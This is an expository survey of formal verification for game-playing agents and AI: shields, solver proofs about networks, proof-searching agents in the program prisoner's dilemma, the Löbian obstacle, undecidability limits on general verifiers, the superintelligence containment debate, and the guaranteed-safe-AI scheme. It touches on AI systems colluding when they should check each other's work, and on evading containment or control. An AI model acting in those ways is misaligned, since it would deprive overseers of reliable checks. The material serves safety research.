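Another approach keeps the network but limits what it can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a *shield* between the learning agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replaces the action the agent chose, but only if it is unsafe.

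An action can be unsafe long before anything bad happens. A car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still can. To find the safe actions, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the task as a game against the environment:

1. Start with the set of all states that don't violate the specification.
2. Remove every state from which the environment can force play out of the set in the next step.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

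From each remaining state, the agent can stay in the set forever, and the shield allows exactly the actions that guarantee this. This calculation removes states from a set, whereas the fixpoint calculation for winning positions starts with a small set and adds to it.

The resulting theorem is about the network and the shield together, and it holds for any network. Nobody has to understand the network or prove anything about it, which is a great advantage over the decision tree. Because the theorem holds even for an untrained network, the agent is also safe while it is still learning.

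However, the theorem guarantees only safety. A shield for the rook ending could forbid every move that loses the rook or causes stalemate, and the network could still move the rook back and forth forever. A stronger specification leaves the network fewer choices. In the counter game, a shield that keeps the agent in won positions allows exactly one move each turn, so the shield itself is the complete strategy.

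The passing rule that Wang and colleagues gave KataGo works similarly, though they didn't verify it. It blocks one kind of mistake and weakens KataGo only slightly. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it. But the rule didn't stop the ring attack. A shield that kept KataGo from ever leaving a won position would require knowing which positions are won, and Kharma and Schintke's exact solutions cover only boards with up to 30 points, while a full board has 361.

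Shields for physical systems also depend on a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a simplified model if it includes everything the real environment can do. If the model leaves out ice on the road, the shield will let the car brake too late. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues weaken this requirement in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their shield needs only a range for each probability in the model, such as "the car skids between 1% and 3% of the time". They prove that it allows a policy exactly when that policy meets the specification with the required probability, even if the true values are the worst in their ranges.

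One can estimate these ranges from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with high confidence, and only if the samples come from the environment where the agent will be used. However, their specifications can be any formula of linear temporal logic, which has an operator for "eventually", so they use the word "safety" more broadly than usual.

### Proving properties of the network itself

The remaining approach is to leave the network unchanged and use a solver to check properties of its outputs. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and return the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore linear in each of two cases, so a solver for linear arithmetic can analyze the network by splitting the problem according to which case each unit is in.

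A tiny network for the counter game shows how this works. Write [x] for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network

take(n) = n − 4[n − 3] + 4[n − 4]

has two such units and chooses how many counters to take from a pile of up to seven. For n = 6 it gives 6 − 12 + 8 = 2, which leaves four.

To prove that it always leaves four from a pile of five, six or seven, the solver searches for an n between 5 and 7 where take(n) differs from n − 4. Three of the four combinations of cases require n − 3 or n − 4 to be zero or negative, which is impossible in this range. In the fourth, take(n) = n − 4(n − 3) + 4(n − 4) = n − 4, so no counterexample exists.

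This theorem is about the network itself, not a copy or a shielded version. But it only describes the network's outputs for a certain range of inputs, so it doesn't establish safety or eventual success. Proving that the agent wins also requires the invariant about multiples of four. We know that invariant for the counter game, so we know which property to have the solver check. For Go, nobody knows a comparable property that is simple enough to check in each position and strong enough to imply a win.

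Robustness is a sensible requirement for a robot whose sensors are slightly inaccurate, but it is a poor substitute in Go, where a single stone can decide whether a large group survives. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by one stone, which determines whether the ring is complete. A network whose evaluation never changed between such positions would be wrong in one of them.

The other problem is size. To handle 21 counters, the small network needs ten units, which gives 1,024 combinations of cases. With 401 counters it needs 200 units, which gives 2²⁰⁰ combinations. Only 201 of these are consistent, but the solver has to rule out the rest. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues turned to trees because they considered the verification of deep networks "typically very inefficient if not infeasible". Going by its name, the KataGo network of April 2026 has 40 blocks with 768 channels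 each. On a board with 361 points, that makes about 11 million intermediate values for a single position.

Even a theorem about KataGo's entire network would not cover its search, which evaluates many positions before each move. A proof about KataGo would have to include the search, because KataGo doesn't simply play the move its network rates highest.

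## Agents that choose their moves by searching for proofs

In the examples so far, people prove theorems about an agent, but the agent doesn't use them. A few agents, which exist mainly in theory, search for proofs themselves and choose their moves based on what they find. Researchers usually study them in a game between two programs that can read each other's source code.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

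In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating.

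The argument assumes that one player's choice can't depend on the other's. This changes if people submit programs to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither person could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example uses CliqueBot, which J. V. Howard had already described in 1988. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a person who replaces one of them with another program gets at most 1. But if someone adds a comment to the code of one CliqueBot, both defect.

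A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. If both programs do this, each simulation contains another, and neither program finishes.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the simulation with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot has a single decision rule:

**Cooperate if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise defect.**

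Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can also express statements about programs.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it finds an easy proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot finds no such proof for DefectBot, which always defects, and so it defects too. For the same reason FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

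Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so one might expect an endless regress in which both searches fail and both programs defect. When Critch put a version of the question of what two FairBots do to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

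### Löb's theorem

Write □p for "PA proves p". This is itself a statement about numbers, namely that some number encodes a proof of p, so PA can prove things about it. Three facts are important here:

1. If PA proves p, then PA also proves □p, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation.
2. PA proves that □(p → q) and □p together imply □q, because one can join the two proofs.
3. PA proves that □p implies □□p. This is the first fact, proved inside PA.

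Since □p → p means "if PA proves p, then p is true", one might expect PA to prove it for every p. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it doesn't:

**If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.**

PA can therefore prove □p → p only for statements p that it proves anyway. For example, if PA proved that 0 = 1 is true if it has a proof, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. This means PA can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

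The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves this sentence, then p." The encoding of sentences as numbers makes this possible, and PA proves that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p. Now suppose that PA proves □p → p. The following argument then works inside PA:

1. Assume □Ψ. Since Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p, it follows that □(□Ψ → p).
2. By the third fact, □□Ψ.
3. By the second fact, steps 1 and 2 give □p.
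4. Since □p → p, it follows that p.
5. Steps 1 to 4 have derived p from □Ψ. This proves □Ψ → p, which is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ.
6. By the first fact, PA also proves □Ψ. Together with □Ψ → p, this gives p.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

1. By their decision rules, □B → A and □A → B.
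2. Assume □(A and B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each, so □A and □B.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. PA has now proved □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

A proof that the other program cooperates therefore exists, and each FairBot finds it. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The two FairBots don't need identical code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different theories, as long as both theories contain enough arithmetic for the argument above.

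But the outcome does depend on which move requires a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe CUPOD, a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If their searches are long enough, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with C and D exchanged.

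### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 points by cooperating with CooperateBot, when defecting would get it 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault because many things with fixed behaviour could count as CooperateBots. Their facetious example is a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two conditions hold:

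- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

FairBot meets the second condition, but PA alone cannot prove this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Ruling out such a proof requires the assumption that PA is consistent, which is an axiom of PA+1.

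With the second condition settled, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the reverse is also true. This is the same circle as between two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again shows that both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate as well, since PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The two programs earn:

| Opponent | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
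|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. If it searched only for proofs about the opponent's move against PrudentBot, it could not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it.

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot is too cautious to cooperate with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it, even though the same caution helps PrudentBot against other opponents.

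### Calculating the outcomes

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, programs whose moves depend only on whether certain statements about their opponent's moves are provable. The outcome of a game between two modal agents is always computable, even though Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that predicts the behaviour of every program.

The calculation evaluates the decision rules at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "PA proves p" counts as true if p is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so everything counts as provable there. "PA+1 proves p" follows the same rule, except that p need not be true at level 0.

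| First program's move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The program's real move is the one its row settles on. The level at which the row settles also shows how strong a theory must be to prove the outcome. PA is enough for the first and third rows, the second needs PA+1, and the last needs PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

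Two of the co-authors wrote a program that checked the 2014 paper's results. Maggesi and Perini Brogi later built a prover for the underlying logic inside a proof assistant (*Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, 2022). Given a formula, it produces either a checked theorem or a model in which the formula is false.

### What the theorems assume

These theorems determine the moves of fully specified programs, and like the earlier correctness theorems they are conditional. One condition is that each program reads the code its opponent actually runs. Somebody who shows FairBot the code of CooperateBot but runs DefectBot gets 3 points, because FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, considers such an exchange out of reach for agents built on opaque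 language models and instead proposes a Lean-checked wrapper that makes their commitments binding.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs with only partial information about their opponent's code. Each program receives a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. One variant of FairBot cooperates if the total probability of the opponents that provably cooperate is high enough. Unlike the original FairBot, this variant can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one that does not provably cooperate.

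In simulations with eight kinds of program, Duclaux and colleagues found a sharp threshold for cooperation. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Such cooperation can be undesirable, and Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that collude when they should check each other's work.

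The theory must also be consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove that DefectBot cooperates. In practice, a faulty proof checker is a more likely problem. If FairBot relied on the version of Lean's kernel that accepted a proof of `False` in July 2026, it could find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates and then cooperate with DefectBot.

Finally, FairBot needs enough time. As defined above, it goes through infinitely many possible proofs, so its search against DefectBot would never end.

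### Limited searches

Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters, so it defects if it finds no proof within that limit that its opponent cooperates. With k = 10, it would defect even against CooperateBot, because no useful proof is that short. To show that two FairBots cooperate, one must also show that the proof of cooperation fits within the limit, and Löb's theorem puts no bound on the length of proofs.

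Critch therefore proved a bounded version. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the theory proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. FairBot's decision rule guarantees the premise, so two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough.

The proof fits within the limit because a single argument of fixed length covers all large k at once. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down that number, which has only ten digits even when the limit is a billion characters. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates. The permitted length includes an allowance for the size of the opponent's code.

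The theorem doesn't give the threshold, and a simple search is far too slow to be practical because an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. But Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever order the search follows, so programs that happened to try the right proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. In 2022 the researchers left open whether two FairBots with a guided search could finish on an ordinary computer.

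### Machine-checked results and an open case

In 2026 researchers began to check such results in Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs with limited searches. Without human help, an AI system re-proved 40 of the paper's 45 theorems about these programs' games. Claude agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in Duclaux and colleagues' version. It proves what each program would do, because running the searches would take too long.

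Duclaux and colleagues also refuted an answer that Critch and colleagues gave to an exercise they had labelled easy. The exercise concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues wrote that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate, but with a large enough limit DIMCID defects, even though CooperateBot never does. An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects quickly yields a proof of the statement that makes it defect. Löb's theorem covers this situation and implies that DIMCID defects.

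Duclaux and colleagues also prove what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD and both have the same limit. The two programs are identical except that C and D are exchanged. Critch and colleagues had noticed this symmetry, but it might not hold inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues chose axioms that are symmetric in C and D, so exchanging the two moves turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

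Some games remain undecided because proving that a search fails can be harder than carrying out the search. Suppose a program cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it recognises by searching for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is CUPOD. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBot, which has the same limit, cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the program's search through all proofs of that length fails. A proof this short would settle an open problem about how many characters a theory needs to prove that it has no short contradictions. PrudentBot avoids the corresponding problem by using PA+1, but the only remedy for a program with a limited search is a larger limit.

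### The Löbian obstacle

FairBots benefit from Löb's theorem because their decision rules guarantee □p → p for one particular statement p. The theorem is a problem for an agent that needs □p → p for many statements p that it has not proved.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that build successors similar to themselves. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action is safe. It could build a successor with the same rule and the same theory but a faster search. This looks harmless, because the successor would also act only on proofs. To approve it, the agent would have to prove the following argument in T:

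1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first step by examining the successor's code, but it cannot establish the second in general. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved the second step for all actions, it would prove every action safe, including dangerous ones. Adding the step to T as an axiom creates a stronger theory T′, but the same problem arises for a successor that uses T′.

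This obstacle arises when the agent can't work out in advance what its successor will do, which is usually why it would build a more capable one. It is absent from the counter game because the invariant guarantees in advance that every move leaving a multiple of four is good, so the agent can approve a successor that follows this rule.

### Ways round the obstacle

The agent can build a successor that uses a weaker theory. An agent with PA+1 can rely on PA's proofs of claims such as "this program never loses", where a finite calculation would reveal any failure. If PA proved a false claim of this kind, it could also prove the claim false, so PA would be inconsistent, which contradicts the extra axiom of PA+1. But each successor has a weaker theory than its builder, so an agent that starts with PA+5 can have a chain of only five successors. The last one uses PA and can't approve another in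 this way.

Alternatively, the successor could supply a proof that each action is safe, which the first agent checks. The first agent then learns directly that the action is safe and doesn't need the second step of the argument. However, the first agent has to keep running, and the successor can act only as fast as the first agent can check its proofs.

Some people doubt that the obstacle is a real problem. The forum post *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* suggests that an agent could believe that its logic is reliable without adding this belief to its axioms. A commenter replied that the post doesn't explain how such a belief would affect the agent's reasoning, and that the proofs of the obstacle still seem to apply.

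The agent can also stop demanding proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents could approve similar successors. The paper sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility, which choose the action with the best average outcome according to their own probabilities. Such an agent can approve a successor without proving that each of the successor's actions is safe. However, a good average does not rule out a disastrous action, and the average is only as reliable as the agent's probabilities.

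## What no general verifier can decide

People had to find the correctness proofs for the rook ending and the counter game, and every new agent needs a new proof. A program that could read any agent's code and determine whether the agent meets its specification would save this work. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no such program exists.

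Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always stop with the right answer about whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

### Illegal moves and the halting problem

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever plays an illegal move in the counter game. Take any program M and any input w, and write an agent that does the following on its first turn:

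1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If M stops, it takes four counters, which is illegal.

This agent plays an illegal move exactly if M stops on w. Running the checker on the agent would therefore reveal whether M stops on w, for any M and w. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. If an algorithm H did, we could write a program G that reads a program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G would then run forever if the answer is yes and stop if it is no. H would therefore give the wrong answer when G is given its own code.

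Even if a checker only needs to handle agents that always move, it can't decide whether every such agent plays legally when the pile can have any size. Facing n counters, an agent can run M for n steps, take four counters if M has stopped by then, and otherwise take one. This agent always moves, but it plays an illegal move for some n if and only if M stops. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives a construction of this kind in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. If the pile never exceeds 21 counters, however, a checker can try every pile.

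### Why the chess proof is unaffected

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but Rice also wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The king and rook proof concerns one strategy, and the rules were chosen with a proof in mind. Its lemmas are stated in linear arithmetic, which is too weak to describe an arbitrary program, so the halting problem can't arise in it.

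For a single program, the question is always decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. But people may not know which one does. Pérez-Acle describes a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

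A particular theory may also be unable to prove that a safe program is safe. Suppose an agent searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and plays an illegal move only if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the agent never plays an illegal move, but proving this requires a stronger theory such as PA+1.

### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Their program HaltHarm runs any given program on any given input and harms humans if that program halts. An algorithm that could predict harm for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem.

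This proves that no algorithm can predict harm for all programs, but a superintelligence would be a single program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that the superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They also assume that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They consider it useless to restrict the machine to programs that people can verify, because such programs could not solve problems as complex as epidemics and poverty. They conclude that containment is incomputable and that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate.

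*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that engineers want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

This answer is incomplete, because a single program that runs whatever code it receives, as HaltHarm does, can be as hard to predict as all programs together. CSER therefore adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and doubts that high intelligence requires executing them. It also acknowledges that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

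The reply could have gone further, since even an agent that runs arbitrary code can be provably safe. Suppose an agent for the counter game runs any program its opponent sends, in isolation and for at most a minute. If the program suggests a legal move, the agent plays it, and otherwise it takes one counter. All its moves are legal, and the proof is one line long. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same safeguard for any AI model that always stops. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces it with an acceptable one if necessary.

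The hard part is writing the judge. Testing whether a move is legal is easy, but nobody has a formal definition of harm to humans or an exact model of what an action will cause. These gaps in the specification and the world model are a serious obstacle to containment, and they would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which write the most symbols of all the programs of their size that eventually stop. No algorithm can recognise them at every size. The paper mentions about 40 machines with only five states that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for all five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq.

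### Systems that stop and systems that change

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy the judge. They propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the systems always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, one can in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. An agent that runs a network in a loop may run forever, so they recommend a built-in step limit.

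Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can rewrite itself, because the guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure, provided the language has at least one symbol for a relation between two objects. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its next version will still be safe, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

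The conclusion is right about a method for all systems, but some individual systems can still be verified. For example, an agent might rewrite itself forever but install a new version only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it. One proof about the checker and the installation procedure would cover every version, even though the agent's behaviour could keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such safeguards sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, which is fair, but a restricted system may still be useful.

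### Behaviours too complex to certify?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record can print it.

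Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses this measure to look for limits on verification. Here x encodes a single act of an AI system, consisting of its input, its output and the policy that applies. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem requires a formal theory T with three properties:

- T proves only true statements.
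- A program can list all of T's proofs.
- T can express both P(x) and K(x) > n.

Then T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is above a threshold that depends on T.

To see why, suppose T proves such a statement for a very large n. A program can go through the proofs of T, stop at the first one that proves "P(x) and K(x) > n" for some specific x, and output that x. Apart from n, the program has a fixed length, say a million bits. If n is two million, writing it into the program adds only a few dozen bits. The program outputs x, so K(x) is well below two million. But T proves only true statements, so K(x) must be more than two million, which is a contradiction.

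Hasan also assumes that compliant behaviour is plentiful, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ of the m-bit strings comply. Fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings have a complexity below m − d, so there are compliant strings of arbitrarily high complexity.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't use any facts about P. The theorem shows only that T can't prove that x is complex, and T may still prove P(x). Suppose the policy is to play legal moves in the counter game, and the number of counters in the pile is a random number with a million binary digits. The agent takes one counter. The string x is then very complex, but a short calculation proves that the move is legal.

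Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to every output. This works in the counter example, where a proof exists. If the conclusion about verifiers were correct, the remedy would fail for the outputs that conclusion covers, because T would contain no proof to attach.

### No finite rulebook

Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions that do support it. A gatekeeper reads programs and has a rulebook for recognising the permitted ones. The theorem has three hypotheses:

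- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, and have no limit on time or memory.
- Whether a program is permitted depends only on what an observer can see it do.
- For every program in the rulebook, there is a finite certificate that a checker can verify in finite time.

If the norm is "never play an illegal move", a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that violate it, with the number of steps after which the illegal move occurs as the certificate, but no rulebook covers exactly the programs that comply. If the norm is "always answer eventually", a liveness property, no rulebook covers exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that violate it.

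Pérez-Acle also constructs, for any given sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook has no certificate for. Let q be a program that searches for a certificate that q itself is safe, and plays an illegal move if it finds one. A standard construction lets a program use its own code in this way. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, q would find it and play the illegal move, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q. The search never succeeds, so q never plays the illegal move and is safe. q is longer than the checker's code by only a constant number of bits.

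Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can use this argument to see that q is safe. They can extend the rulebook to include q, but the extended rulebook will miss another safe program, just as PA+1 proves the consistency of PA but not its own.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and sound methods determined whether the program was safe for 98.2% of them. Real software is much longer, so we can't assume the same percentage holds for it.

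### Refusing safe programs

A checker that always stops and never accepts an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside the Linux kernel, rejects any program it can't prove safe.

A crude checker can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle also classified all programs of a simple kind with three to five states. A rule that accepts only programs containing no forbidden operation never accepted an unsafe one, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

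A checker rarely needs to accept every safe program, though. Someone who wants a chess agent needs only one program that passes, and can rewrite any program the checker rejects. Pérez-Acle makes this precise. A checker that always stops can do its job if and only if some decidable set contains every program it must accept and no forbidden one. It may accept or reject any other safe program.

Another approach, called proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with its own proof of safety for the checker to verify. Somebody still has to find the proof, and the checker still rejects safe programs such as q, which have no proof in the accepted theory. Asking the programmer for the proof makes sense when the programmer knows why the program works, as with the rule about multiples of four. It helps less with a player like KataGo, because training produces weights without an argument that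 they are right.

### Limits of cost

Many questions about games are decidable but too expensive to answer. Unlimited computing time would remove this obstacle, but not the one Rice found.

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? | Cost of the obvious method |
|---|---|---|
| Can White force a win from the starting position in chess? | Yes | a search through an enormous number of positions |
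| Does a given program play an illegal move within T steps? | Yes | T steps |
| Does a given program with m bits of memory ever play an illegal move? | Yes | about 2ᵐ steps |
| Does a given program with unlimited memory ever play an illegal move? | No | |

The third question is decidable because a program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has not played an illegal move after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Real computers belong in this row, but the method takes about 10³⁰ steps for a program with only 100 bits of memory.

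No checker that is right about every program can avoid such long running times. For the second question, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finished well before step T, its answer would be wrong. An always-correct checker therefore takes roughly as long on this program as running it would, even though the program's code is short.

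This lower bound again applies to methods that must work for all programs, and a proof about one program can take far less work. Checking the king-and-rook strategy position by position takes longer on larger boards, while the single proof in Isabelle covers every board size.

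## Proposals to extend such proofs to complex AI systems

The limits on general verifiers do not rule out a proof about one particular AI system, however complex. But the rules of a board game already provide most of what such a proof needs. They specify exactly what every move does, so the axioms G can be complete. They define winning, so the claim C takes a line or two, and they restrict the opponent to a known list of moves in each position. A system that drives a car or gives medical advice has no such specification, so somebody has to write one.

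### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general scheme. They call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

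A theorem of this kind still has the form "G and A together imply C", with the world model as G. The guarantee can also be weaker than a theorem, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. Two of the paper's examples show how much more there is to write than in the counter game:

| | Counter game | Self-driving car | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | three axioms | the rest of the vehicle, other road users, streets, weather, and people's preferences | how the structure of molecules relates to disease |
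| Specification | the agent takes the last counter | an ordered set of driving rules, and a smaller core set for unfamiliar situations | reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, accept useful ones |
| System | one decision rule | several neural networks combined with ordinary software | an AI that screens each requested sequence |

The scheme works with any AI, even an opaque network, as long as the verifier can confirm that every output meets the specification. Similarly, a verified checker can check a strategy proposed by any program. A shield around a learning agent applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

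### Grades of assurance

For each of the three parts, Dalrymple and colleagues give a scale of how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales are separate, so level 4 on one is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
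| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | an automated search for inputs that cause failures |
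| 5 | none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | rules that an AI assembles from parts audited by people | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | a method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
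| 9 | | | a sound bound on the probability of failure, which a proof can bring down to zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

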